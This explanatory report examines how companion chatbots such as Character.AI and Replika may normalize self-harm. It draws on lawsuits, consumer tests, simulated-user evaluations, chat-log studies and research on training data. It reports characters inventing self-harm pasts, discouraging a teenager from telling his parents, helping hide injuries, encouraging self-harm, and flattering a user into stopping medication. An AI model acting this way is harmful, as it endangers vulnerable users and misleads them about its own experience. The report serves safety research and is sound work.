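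Some replies took his self-harm more seriously. One character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to call a hotline first. Another, called Bully Xiao, criticized him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. A.F. found few such replies. Her lawyers say that the service itself never showed a warning or a source of help, even after J.F. wrote that it was a miracle he still had the will to live.

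Shonie's message is a lived-experience claim, the most peer-like kind of statement a persona can make. Shonie's creator may have written a history of self-harm into the persona's description, or the model may have made one up during the conversation. The lawyers attribute such messages to patterns in the model's training text.

### The chats and the six signs of normalization

The table compares J.F.'s chats with the six signs of normalization found on message boards.

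| Sign | What the complaint describes | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Routine talk | Extensive discussion of self-harm with several characters, although Shonie treated its own self-harm as a painful secret | Partial |
| Approval of the act | Shonie's mention of brief relief; a general allegation that the chatbot pushed J.F. to self-harm | Partial |
| Shared identity | A bond between J.F. and Shonie, but no wider group of people who self-harm | Weak |
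| Competition | Nothing comparable | Absent |
| Exchange of techniques | J.F.'s statement to his mother that the app had told him how to self-harm | Alleged, but the quoted messages contain no instructions |
| Secrecy or discouragement of help | Advice that his parents would not care about his injuries | Clear |

Discouraging someone from seeking help is the clearest match and probably the most dangerous one. J.F. had already decided to tell his parents, as a counsellor would have hoped, and the character gave him a reason not to.

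How far Shonie approved of self-harm depends on the rest of the message. If Shonie also said that it was glad to have stopped, the message was closer to a recovery story than to the praise of self-harm found on some websites. But telling a distressed teenager that self-harm brings relief could still make it more attractive, even if the speaker is glad to have stopped.

Bully Xiao's criticism resembles the Swedish site's contempt for "posers", which gave members a reason to prove that their suffering was real. The complaint does not describe J.F. trying to prove anything to Bully Xiao, so it gives no sign that the insult led to competition.

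Another difference is that many forum members had hurt themselves before they joined. A kind reply from another member can make that self-harm seem normal. If A.F. is right, J.F. had never self-harmed and had not asked about it when Shonie raised the subject, so Shonie's message would have introduced the idea.

### Several peers played by one model

A single chatbot can do little to make self-harm look common, but Character.AI lets a user consult many characters. Agreement among several forum members carries some weight because they are separate people who formed their own opinions. Characters that run on the same model can agree simply because the model tends to take the user's side.

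When J.F. complained about his parents, one character called them overprotective, another accused them of neglect, and a third, based on a video-game figure, called them weird and controlling. To a lonely 15-year-old, this could have looked like three friends reaching the same conclusion. He presumably knew that the video-game figure was not a real person, but hearing the same opinion repeatedly may still have influenced him.

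The effect was weaker for self-harm itself, because Shonie was the only character quoted in the complaint who claimed to have self-harmed. On a forum, J.F. could have met many people with that history.

Having many characters also makes good advice easier to avoid. J.F. could leave the character that recommended a hotline and talk to one that told him what he wanted to hear. When a forum member objects to a dangerous post, by contrast, the objection stays in the thread for the next reader.

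### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

In A.F.'s account, J.F. downloaded the app, his health declined, and at some point he began to self-harm, which is the order one would expect if the chatbot had caused the harm. But the account of the self-harm chats includes no dates for the chats or for when J.F. first hurt himself. The sequence is also hard to follow, because the lawyers describe the message blaming his parents for his self-harm before they say that he "eventually" began to self-harm. The message makes sense only if he had already started or the character believed he had.

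J.F.'s earlier decline makes it harder to tell what caused his self-harm. If he was already depressed when Shonie sent its message, the depression may have led to both his self-harm and his long conversations about being unhappy. But his conversations with the app might also have caused the depression, as A.F. alleges. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how J.F. felt before he downloaded the app and how his mood changed from week to week.

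The complaint reproduces only a fraction of what J.F.'s parents found and captured, and A.F.'s lawyers wrote that the defendants alone held the remaining data. The full, dated chat logs would show who first mentioned self-harm, how much time J.F. spent with each character, and whether his use of the app rose before or after his mood fell. They would also show how typical the published messages were. Lawyers choose excerpts that support their case, so helpful replies may have been more common than the complaint suggests.

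J.F.'s decline in 2023 and the idea of self-harm could plausibly have come from something other than the chatbot. Self-harm is common among adolescents and often begins in the mid-teens. J.F. had struggled at school before, and he was fighting with his parents over his phone. He could have seen self-harm somewhere else without their knowledge, though there is no evidence that he did. They believed he was not using social media, but they had also failed to notice his use of Character.AI for about seven months.

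Such an explanation would also have to account for J.F.'s statement that the app had told him how to self-harm. His statement is direct evidence, though people can be mistaken about why they started doing something, especially when a worried parent is asking.

It is easier to argue that Character.AI made J.F.'s problems worse than that it led him to start hurting himself. A character discouraged him from asking his parents for help. Nobody can know whether he would otherwise have asked them, as he had planned, but the reply made him less likely to.

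Even if the app caused the harm, Shonie's invented history of self-harm may have had little to do with it. Other characters allegedly sent J.F. sexual messages, taunted him for not standing up to his parents and suggested that killing them would be an understandable response to screen-time limits. Any of these conversations could have hurt an isolated teenager.

J.F. was still very ill long after his mother found the app. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee that September, she said he had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring. A quick recovery would have been some evidence that the app had harmed him, but his long illness is consistent with the app having harmed him or not, since harm can outlast its cause.

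### Characters that users built around self-harm

Other characters on the service, like Shonie, had a history of self-harm. In late 2024, journalists at the technology news site Futurism ran simple keyword searches on Character.AI from an account with a stated age of 14. They found dozens of characters built around self-harm, which together had hundreds of thousands of chats. Many of the scenes took place in schools or involved parents, so the journalists thought that young people had probably made the characters or were their intended audience.

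One profile described a character that struggled with self-harm and offered support to others who did too. When the journalists opened a chat, the character role-played hurting itself. When they wrote that they also self-harmed, the character relaxed and tried to bond with them. It also answered a question about hiding injuries from family. No warning or helpline appeared, even after the journalists wrote that they could not stop.

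This conversation resembles a pro-self-harm forum more than J.F.'s published chats do. The character treated self-harm as a current part of its life, used it as the basis for a friendship and helped conceal it. A peer-support service would want a moderator with this history to be well established in recovery. On Character.AI, anyone could give a character the same history and describe it as a source of support.

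People who already self-harm may be more likely to search for such characters, which could explain a high rate of self-harm among the characters' users. The number of chats is also a poor guide to audience size, because one person can start many. The journalists testing the service asked leading questions that an ordinary user might not have asked.

Jill Emanuele, a psychologist who read the logs for Futurism, was particularly worried about characters that mixed self-harm with romance. A teenager might learn from them that self-harm brings care and attention. That would be reinforcement, but nobody tested whether it happened to these users.

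### The transcripts in Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, with many specific allegations blacked out. He filed the full text in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations that the state dates to 2025, after J.F.'s mother had sued.

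When a user wrote that they were considering self-harm, one chatbot encouraged them, presented it as a way to feel better, and suggested how to do it. Another chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. In March 2025, a user told the company's help centre that a character had become aggressive and urged them to kill themselves.

The message about self-harm expresses approval of the act and suggests a technique. The messages quoted in J.F.'s case express only partial approval and contain no instructions. The most explicit encouragement in either case came from a chatbot that, in Horwitz's account, did not claim to have self-harmed, so a rule against invented personal histories would not have stopped it.

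The users in these conversations may have been distressed, or they may have been testing the chatbot. Kentucky alleges that at least some of them were children, but the filing does not give every user's age. The transcripts can show that the service sometimes produced such messages in 2025, but they are little help in determining how often it did so or what happened to the people who read them.

### The company's response and the settlement

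Character Technologies first tried to move the Texas case out of open court. In April 2025 a judge sent the claims to private arbitration, giving his reasons orally rather than in the written order, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). A.F. told the Senate that the company relied on a contract that capped its liability at $100 and that J.F. had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the company then refused to take part when her family started arbitration to challenge the contract.

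The lawsuit also involved an 11-year-old girl. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge allowed the claims of one of the two children to resume in court because an arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover them.

That month the company announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with characters from 24 November 2025. They could still use other features, including Stories, in which they choose characters and set up a scenario for them. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the limit achieved little because children could get around it, for example by entering a false date of birth.

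An effective age limit would have kept J.F. from having these conversations at 15. It would not have changed what the characters wrote to adults, and many people who self-harm are over 18. The limit removed helpful conversations as well as harmful ones, though that loss is easier to accept for a service built for entertainment than for one that offers trained support.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits by families, including the Texas cases, according to the Associated Press (2026). The parties to J.F.'s case told the court on 6 January that they expected the agreement to resolve similar cases too, and asked it to pause proceedings (Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. ABC 17 News quoted a statement, issued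 after the settlement news, that credited Character.AI with decisive steps on teenage safety over the previous year.

Courts usually dismiss settled claims without deciding who was right. The public therefore never saw the two sides argue over J.F.'s medical history, and no expert testified at a trial about what caused his self-harm. A settlement isn't evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even if it expects to win.

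The nearest thing to a ruling on the merits came in another case against the same defendants, brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the decision did not establish what caused Setzer's death. The January settlement also covered this case.

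### The bankruptcy and the missing records

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed its full complaint. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed its failure on high development costs.

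The service itself is likely to survive. On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals still need approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

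Existing adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but the announcement does not explain what will happen to those records. They may be the only way to find out how many other children heard from a character that it had once hurt itself, and what the children wrote back.

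## What tests and chat logs show about current chatbots

The records of children's chats on Character.AI may never become public, but anyone with an account can talk to the characters and keep a copy. Two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, did this with five characters that offered therapy or psychiatric help, and published the results in *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). On the report's cover, a "chatbot therapist" tells the user, "I've lived pieces of this too."

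### Five therapist characters on Character.AI

One researcher searched Character.AI for therapist and psychiatrist characters, chose the most popular general ones, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. In every conversation, the researcher played the same fictional adult, who had anxiety and depression, was unhappy with an antidepressant and distrusted the psychiatrist who had prescribed it. This user talked about medication, not self-harm, so the test can only suggest how these characters would answer someone who self-harms.

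Two of the five began with sound advice and later abandoned it. When the user first thought of stopping the medication, in the 48th message, the character labelled Therapist 1 asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. About 15 messages later, it praised the user's courage in deciding to stop. It soon went back to warning about withdrawal and recommending a doctor's supervision, but 29 messages after that warning it supplied its own schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, it suggested setting professional advice aside for a moment.

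The psychiatrist character held out longer: it kept steering the user back to the real psychiatrist and supported coming off the drug only about 90 messages after it first came up. Lu and colleagues found a similar drift in therapy-like conversations, but nobody measured the internal activity of these characters.

The clearest claim of lived experience came from Therapist 3, a "virtual therapist" according to its profile. It wrote that it had "been there too", on a medication that everyone else thought was right, and had felt too broken for doctors to fix. Hengesbach and Winters list this message as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The message agrees with the user, but the chatbot also invents a past as a patient, which makes the agreement more persuasive.

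Therapist 3 is the only character that a reader can match to a claimed past, because the report does not name the character behind the line on the cover. The most dangerous advice, a plan for stopping medication, came from two other characters. All five flattered the user at some point. The test included only one conversation per character, so it shows that characters on the service can claim a past, but not how often they do.

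### Simulated users of companion apps

To collect more conversations, researchers often have one language model play the user while another system replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used this method to test Replika, a companion app that users can set up as a friend or a romantic partner. The study's nine fictional users were a man and a woman with each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder) and a man from the misogynistic "incel" community.

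Each fictional user first spent 40 exchanges getting to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend. The researchers then took the conversations through a total of 25 risky situations, including withdrawal from friends and self-harm as a way to cope. A second program checked every message from the simulated user and had it rewritten if it strayed from the character or the situation. Another model labelled the resulting 1,674 exchanges. On a sample of 250, its labels for whether a reply was harmful matched the researchers' 86.8% of the time.

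The labelling model classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. Of all the replies, 90.9% supported the user or mirrored what they had said, 3.3% redirected them, and 1.4% refused or set a limit. Support was usually harmless, but when users said they intended to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

The paper's abstract lists self-harm among the things Replika frequently mirrored or normalized, but the detailed results are milder. In the situation about self-harm as a way of coping, 6.2% of the replies were harmful, probably two out of 32. Some of Replika's replies did approve of self-injury by presenting it as an understandable way to cope. The rate of harmful replies was far higher in some of the situations about eating disorders, where it reached 62.5%.

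Replika did much worse when the depressed users talked about withdrawing from other people. On that topic, 46.9% of its replies were harmful, often because it told users that it was all the company they needed. Such replies were also the clearest sign of normalization in J.F.'s chats, and a test that checked only for praise of self-harm would miss them.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the exercise on Character.AI and judged 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. Emotion-classification software labeled 15.1% of Character.AI's replies as caring, compared with 20.7% of Replika's, so a warmer tone alone does not explain the harm.

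### Simulated teenagers and general assistants

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general assistants with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which began with 106 situations. The researchers turned these into 983 versions that differed in how the teenager behaved. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy of the conversation and refused in the other. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbot configurations, including recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. A separate model scored the replies on 22 safety criteria.

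The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9% when the researchers added a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The prompt hardly helped with self-harm. With or without it, the chatbots failed to respond properly in close to 75% of the cases where the self-harm criterion applied.

Two features of the scoring make that figure less alarming than it sounds. First, to pass this criterion, a chatbot had to check for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm, so a kind reply that left out these questions would fail. Encouraging self-harm or helping to hide it falls under a different criterion. Second, each situation had about nine versions, and a chatbot that failed any one of them failed the situation.

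Still, leaving out the questions can matter. In one published exchange, Grok 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm, then chose not to ask about it. When models skipped a step they had recognized as relevant, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. In another published exchange, a chatbot supported a teenager's secrecy when self-harm was a risk. Both responses can be explained without a peer-like persona.

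In one long exchange, a simulated 14-year-old pressed GPT-5.6 Luna to claim feelings. The teenager said they had talked to the chatbot every night for ten months and asked whether it really cared. It answered that it had no feelings or consciousness. The teenager then asked it to say "I love you". It refused several times, offered the words as pretend, and finally wrote them with no disclaimer. When the teenager asked it to say that it meant them, it refused again, and it later apologized for having blurred the boundary.

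The assistant never claimed to have feelings, but it did write the sentence it had called misleading. A user who kept begging a chatbot to say that it had also self-harmed might get it to comply in the same way. Mock and colleagues did not test this, and none of their 22 criteria covers a chatbot's claims about its own past.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

*SAFE-Teen* provides good evidence about how the chatbots behave because its simulated users let researchers repeat a conversation and change one thing at a time, which they could not do with a person in distress. The copies of each conversation were identical until the simulated teenager accepted or refused help, so the refusal is the likely cause of any consistent difference afterwards. Refusing help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the safety prompt, but by only 1.6 points with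 it.

Tests with simulated teenagers cannot show whether a chatbot makes self-harm seem more ordinary to its users or leads them to self-harm more, no matter how many conversations researchers run. A simulated teenager has no beliefs about self-harm that a reply could change, and does nothing after the conversation ends.

Simulations also cannot show how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. Researchers choose dangerous situations on purpose, so Replika's 15.2% rate does not apply to ordinary use. The program that kept the simulated users on topic may have raised the rate too, because a real person might calm down after a good answer, change the subject or close the app.

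The simulated users may not talk like the people they represent. Clinicians rated the *SAFE-Teen* simulator "very realistic" or "mostly realistic" in all 12 of their assessments when the team was choosing it, but no teenagers checked its messages. Juneja and Lomidze had their simulator fill in standard questionnaires for depression and other conditions, and its scores were in the severe or clinical range. These scores show that a model can answer a questionnaire as a depressed person would, but they are weaker evidence that it talks to a companion chatbot as a depressed person would.

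Another weakness of *SAFE-Teen* is that its conversations are short, at 20 exchanges, or 40 messages. The consumer groups' test user did not mention stopping medication to Therapist 1 until the 48th message, so a test as short as *SAFE-Teen* would have ended before the character gave any advice about it.

### Logs from people who were harmed

Real logs can be much longer. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came through a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and less often GPT-5. Both are now well behind the most capable models.

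The team wrote 28 labels for things that users and chatbots said, and had a model apply them to every message. Two researchers then checked each message the model flagged as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and confirmed 69.

Three of the labels separate kinds of reply that a reader could easily confuse. One is for acknowledging the feelings behind thoughts of self-harm, another for discouraging self-harm, and a third for encouraging it or making it easier. After the 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, or about seven times. (One reply can have several labels, so the figures overlap.)

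The 66.2% is mostly good news because it concerns sympathy for the user's feelings, not for the act, but it is worrying that discouragement was less common than sympathy. The 9.9% is more serious than the *SAFE-Teen* figure for self-harm, which concerns unasked questions. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied or stated that it was conscious or had feelings, and such messages appeared in 18 of the 19 logs. They were associated with conversations that went on more than 50% longer. Users often raised the subject themselves. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience within the next three messages.

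A chatbot that says it feels lonely tonight is claiming sentience, but it is not claiming lived experience unless it also invents a past. Claims about a past might well have received the same label, so the 21.2% could include some, but the label does not distinguish the two kinds of claim.

These people are also far from typical. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and most users never have such an experience. The logs are best read as showing what can happen when a conversation goes badly wrong over months. Moore and colleagues also cannot tell from them whether the chatbot's claims made the conversations longer or long conversations led the chatbot to make the claims.

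### What people with suicidal thoughts say about chatbots

People who had bad experiences had more reason to donate their logs. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) recruited users more broadly. They first read 230 Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had a mental health problem and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of those surveyed, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 20.8% had injured themselves without intending to die.

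Nearly three quarters of participants (74.8%) said their chatbot conversations were often or very often helpful, and people with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others. Staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to 107 participants, and 65 of them said a chatbot helped with this often or almost every time.

Only 3.0% said the conversations were often harmful, but 54.0% at some point had a chatbot encourage or normalize harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to other people, or reinforce an unrealistic belief. The second figure includes anyone who had received even one such reply in a year. It was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

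People who used chatbots more did not report more of these replies. Those in crisis may bring up more dangerous subjects, giving the chatbot more chances to respond badly, or the replies may have made some people worse. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it depends on what people remember. It also leaves out anyone who died or was too ill to take part.

Participants most often chose a chatbot over a person because they did not want to burden or worry anyone (62.4%). Varadarajan and colleagues point out that participants did not describe a fellow sufferer when explaining what they valued. A character that confides its own self-harm, as one allegedly did to J.F., may even undo the advantage of not burdening anyone by giving the user someone else to worry about.

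Participants ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations first among seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot and emotional warmth last, though they rated both as important. They tended to report better outcomes if their chatbots were warm (a correlation of 0.36) and worse outcomes if their chatbots agreed with everything (a correlation of 0.39 with negative outcomes).

Participants who received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Some people who were advised to contact a friend, relative or peer may have had more friends to call, but the findings are still a reason to judge a chatbot by more than whether it gave a helpline number.

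### Companion chatbots against general assistants

Replika's 15.2% can't be compared with the 43.3% in *SAFE-Teen* to rank the two kinds of chatbot, because the first is a share of individual replies and the second is a share of criteria failed, counting the worst version of each situation. Replika was also tested with simulated romantic partners, and the assistants with simulated teenagers.

Comparisons within a study are safer, and they show wide differences among products of the same kind. Character.AI's rate of harmful replies was more than twice Replika's. Among the assistants tested without the safety prompt, failure rates ran from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user's choice of product may therefore matter as much as whether the company calls it a companion.

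People can also turn a general assistant into a companion. Most of the identifiable chats in the delusional-spirals logs were with ChatGPT models, yet chatbots in the logs declared love and claimed to be conscious. The survey of people with suicidal thoughts included users of both general assistants and companion chatbots but did not separate the two groups.

Companion services probably carry extra risk because of the instructions they give their models. The safety prompt in *SAFE-Teen* cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15% without changing the models. A character description that calls for devotion, secrets and a troubled past is also an instruction to the model, and could make such failures more common. The explicit encouragement in Kentucky's lawsuit came from a companion service, but nobody has tested that service and a general assistant on the same conversations about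 self-harm.

### Whether anyone measured the claim itself

A researcher can't blame a bad reply on a peer-like persona without separating the claim of a shared past from the other traits that tend to come with it. Therapist 3's message was warm, flattering and critical of doctors, and it included an invented history. If a user stopped taking medication after reading it, any of these could have been the reason.

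| Study | Flattery or agreement | Warmth | Help or referral | Claimed feelings | Claimed past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hengesbach and Winters | Examples only | Not separated | Examples only | Not measured | Quoted as an example of flattery |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Counted together with warmth | Counted together with agreement | Redirection counted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mock and colleagues | Not measured by itself | Not measured by itself | Scored | Not measured by itself | Not measured |
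| Moore and colleagues | Several labels | Labels for affection and for acknowledging feelings | Counted as discouraging self-harm | Counted | Not measured |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Asked | Asked | Asked | Asked | Not asked |

None of these studies measured lived-experience claims separately, so they don't show how often current chatbots claim to have self-harmed or whether the claim makes a chatbot's other replies worse. On Replika and Character.AI, a message such as "I did that too" would probably have been counted as support and mirroring, along with thousands of ordinary kind remarks.

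*From Lived Experience to Insight*, a 2025 FAccT conference paper described by Moore and colleagues, presents a taxonomy of 21 harmful psychological effects on users, including over-reliance, emotional attachment and social withdrawal. Chandra and colleagues built the taxonomy from a survey of users and workshops with experts, and the "lived experience" in the title refers to users' experience. A chatbot's invented past could contribute to several of these effects, but so could flattery or constant availability, so listing attachment as a harm does not show what caused it.

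Existing methods could answer part of the question with fairly little work. Researchers could give the same model two character descriptions, identical except for one sentence saying whether the character had self-harmed. They could run both through the same simulated conversations and compare how often each character approved of self-harm, passed on techniques or argued against telling anyone. If the two did equally badly, the invented history of self-harm would not be what made the replies harmful. If the character with that history did worse, researchers would still need to find out whether real users believed it.

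## Training data and where a persona's account of self-harm comes from

A character can talk convincingly about having hurt itself only if its model has learned how people with that history talk. J.F.'s lawyers blamed the model's training text. But a model could also learn to talk this way later in its training, or a character description could prompt it to.

The text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, may include forum threads about self-harm, and memoirs and novels in which people hurt themselves. The model can then write in the same voices.

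In later training, a company might use role-play in which characters have painful pasts, or reward replies that users rate highly. If lonely users prefer a character that confides in them, rewarding highly rated replies will make confiding more common, even if nobody at the company meant to teach the model about self-harm.

The character description and the conversation so far then affect which of the voices the model has learned is likely to come out.

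### How a description changes the likely reply

Suppose a user writes that she has had an awful week and has hurt herself again. Suppose also that the model can answer in only three voices. Real models have no fixed set of voices, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Voice | Chance of claiming past self-harm | Chance of approving of self-harm | Weight without a character description | Weight when the description includes past self-harm |
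|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0% | 0% | 98% | 20% |
| Friend who has recovered | 60% | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| Forum member who still self-harms | 80% | 40% | 1% | 50% |

The overall chance of a claim is the sum of each voice's weight times its chance of making the claim. Adding the description raises that chance from 1.4% (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.8) to 58% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8), and the chance of approval from about 0.5% to 21.5%.

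If the character's first reply approves of self-harm, that reply becomes part of the text the model continues. The forum member's voice accounts for 20 percentage points of the 21.5% chance of an approving first reply, so its weight rises from 50% to 93% after such a reply. The chance that the next reply also approves is then about 38%, up from 21.5% for the first.

Suppose the developer had removed forum text from pretraining and the model had never learned the forum member's voice. If the other two voices keep their relative weights, the chance of approval in the first reply falls to 3%. The chance that the reply claims an invented past falls only to 36%, because the recovered friend makes such claims too. In this example, removing forum text reduces approval far more than it reduces invented pasts.

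### What pretraining leaves behind

Models seem to learn character traits very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of OLMo-3 7B, an openly available model, saved at 17 stages of its pretraining. At each stage, the model wrote about a character with a certain trait, such as cruelty, and about one with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases is a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes should make the trait stronger.

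The method worked after only about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early stages could still change the finished model's behaviour. A later stage of training on pairs of better and worse replies weakened the effect for cruelty and sycophancy but did not remove it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training adjusts how strongly a trait shows rather than creating the trait.

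The study covered only four traits, which developed at different rates. Cruelty, which is common online and simple to express, reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Nobody has looked for a vector for speaking as someone who self-harms, which combines a tone, a history and a set of attitudes.

The default assistant also comes partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the direction that marks the assistant role in finished models and applied it to versions that had only been pretrained. This made them more likely to describe supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, when completing a sentence about their job. The assistant therefore appears to draw on human helpers, who have personal histories.

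The amount of text about self-harm in a typical model's training data is hard to estimate. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a sample of 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from an open training dataset, and it marked 5.5% of them as harmful. That figure covers every kind of harm, and posts encouraging self-harm are probably a very small part of it.

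### Models trained on eating-disorder communities

Researchers can find out what a model learns from a community by training it on that community's posts and then questioning it. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities* (2024), Chu, He and colleagues did this with Twitter communities that discussed dieting, body image and eating disorders.

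The team collected 2.6 million tweets by 557,000 users from October 2022 to March 2023. It grouped users who often retweeted one another and sorted the main groups into six communities. One promoted eating disorders, and another criticized the people who did.

For each community, the team trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets. Each tweet served as the answer to a general request, such as "What would you tweet?" The team added 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers so that the model could still do other tasks. Community posts therefore made up at most 16% of the examples.

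The trained copies picked up each community's way of writing. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of tweets. In each pair, one tweet came from a trained copy and the other from an untrained model that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The annotator judged the trained copy's tweet a better match in 248 pairs.

The team then gave the trained copies questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, which is designed for people. They asked each copy every question 50 times and used the most common answer. They used these answers to calculate a score for concern about weight and shape, and to check for three warning signs: rating weight as more important than most other things, reporting at least moderate fear of gaining a little weight, and reporting several harmful ways of controlling weight.

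| Community whose tweets the model learned from | Concern about weight and shape (0 to 100) | Warning signs present |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Keto and other diets | 33.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Body image | 15.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Opposes the promotion of eating disorders | 13.3 | 0 of 3 |

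Some of these answers were claims of lived experience. The questionnaire asks what a person has done in the past three months to control their weight, and the copy trained on tweets from the community that promotes eating disorders reported several such behaviours. It had learned from other people's tweets how someone in that community would probably answer.

The scores are weaker evidence about the communities' members, because no members filled in the questionnaire for comparison. Chu and colleagues also report no scores for an untrained Llama 3, so it is unclear how much training changed each copy's scores. They trained the copies to write tweets, not to answer a distressed person, so the study did not test whether the copies would comfort a user, compete with her or discourage her from getting help.

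### What models already knew, and what communities reward

A companion study, *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024), offers a hint about ordinary models. It used Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022, including posts from a forum for people with eating disorders. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions from batches of comments, along with the answers each forum's members would be likely to give. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on some of this material and tested them on multiple-choice questions.

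For the eating-disorder forum, both trained models chose the expected answer 72.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. When the test covered only topics missing from their training, Llama's score fell to 55.9% and GPT-3.5's to 60.8%.

Llama without the additional training did nearly as well on the first set of questions, choosing the expected answer 65.1% of the time when given only the forum's name. It may have learned about the forum in pretraining or answered some questions from general knowledge about eating disorders. GPT-4o also wrote both the training material and the answer key, so if it misrepresented the forum, a model could score well by repeating the same mistake.

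In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained models on what communities accept. They used posts from eating-disorder communities on Twitter, Reddit and specialized forums, and treated replies, retweets, upvotes and longer threads as signs of acceptance. Their method represents each accepted reply as a point in a mathematical space, where replies with similar meanings lie close together. Of two possible replies to a post, the better one is whichever has more accepted replies to similar posts near it. The model then learns to prefer the better reply in each pair.

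Three language models compared replies for relevance and authenticity to the community. They rated replies from Gerard and Volkova's method above those from ordinary training on the same posts in 54 to 58% of comparisons, according to the paper's results table. The advantage is modest, and a reply can sound authentic without being good for anyone. Gerard and Volkova warn that their method reproduces a community's norms, including harmful ones, and they advise against using it as a general way to train chatbots.

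This warning applies directly to self-harm forums. On some boards, members welcomed replies that played down how serious an injury was. A model trained to write the replies members welcomed would learn to do the same, even if no post openly encouraged self-harm. A company that rewards its model for whatever replies users like could have the same problem without using any forum posts.

### How far the results apply to self-harm

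Communities that promote eating disorders have much in common with pro-self-harm forums, including a shared identity, competition and secrecy. But self-harm has no everyday equivalent of dieting, which is common and socially approved. A model's training data includes a great deal of ordinary weight-loss advice, and the line between that advice and disordered eating is gradual. The high score of the model trained on keto tweets may partly reflect this overlap.

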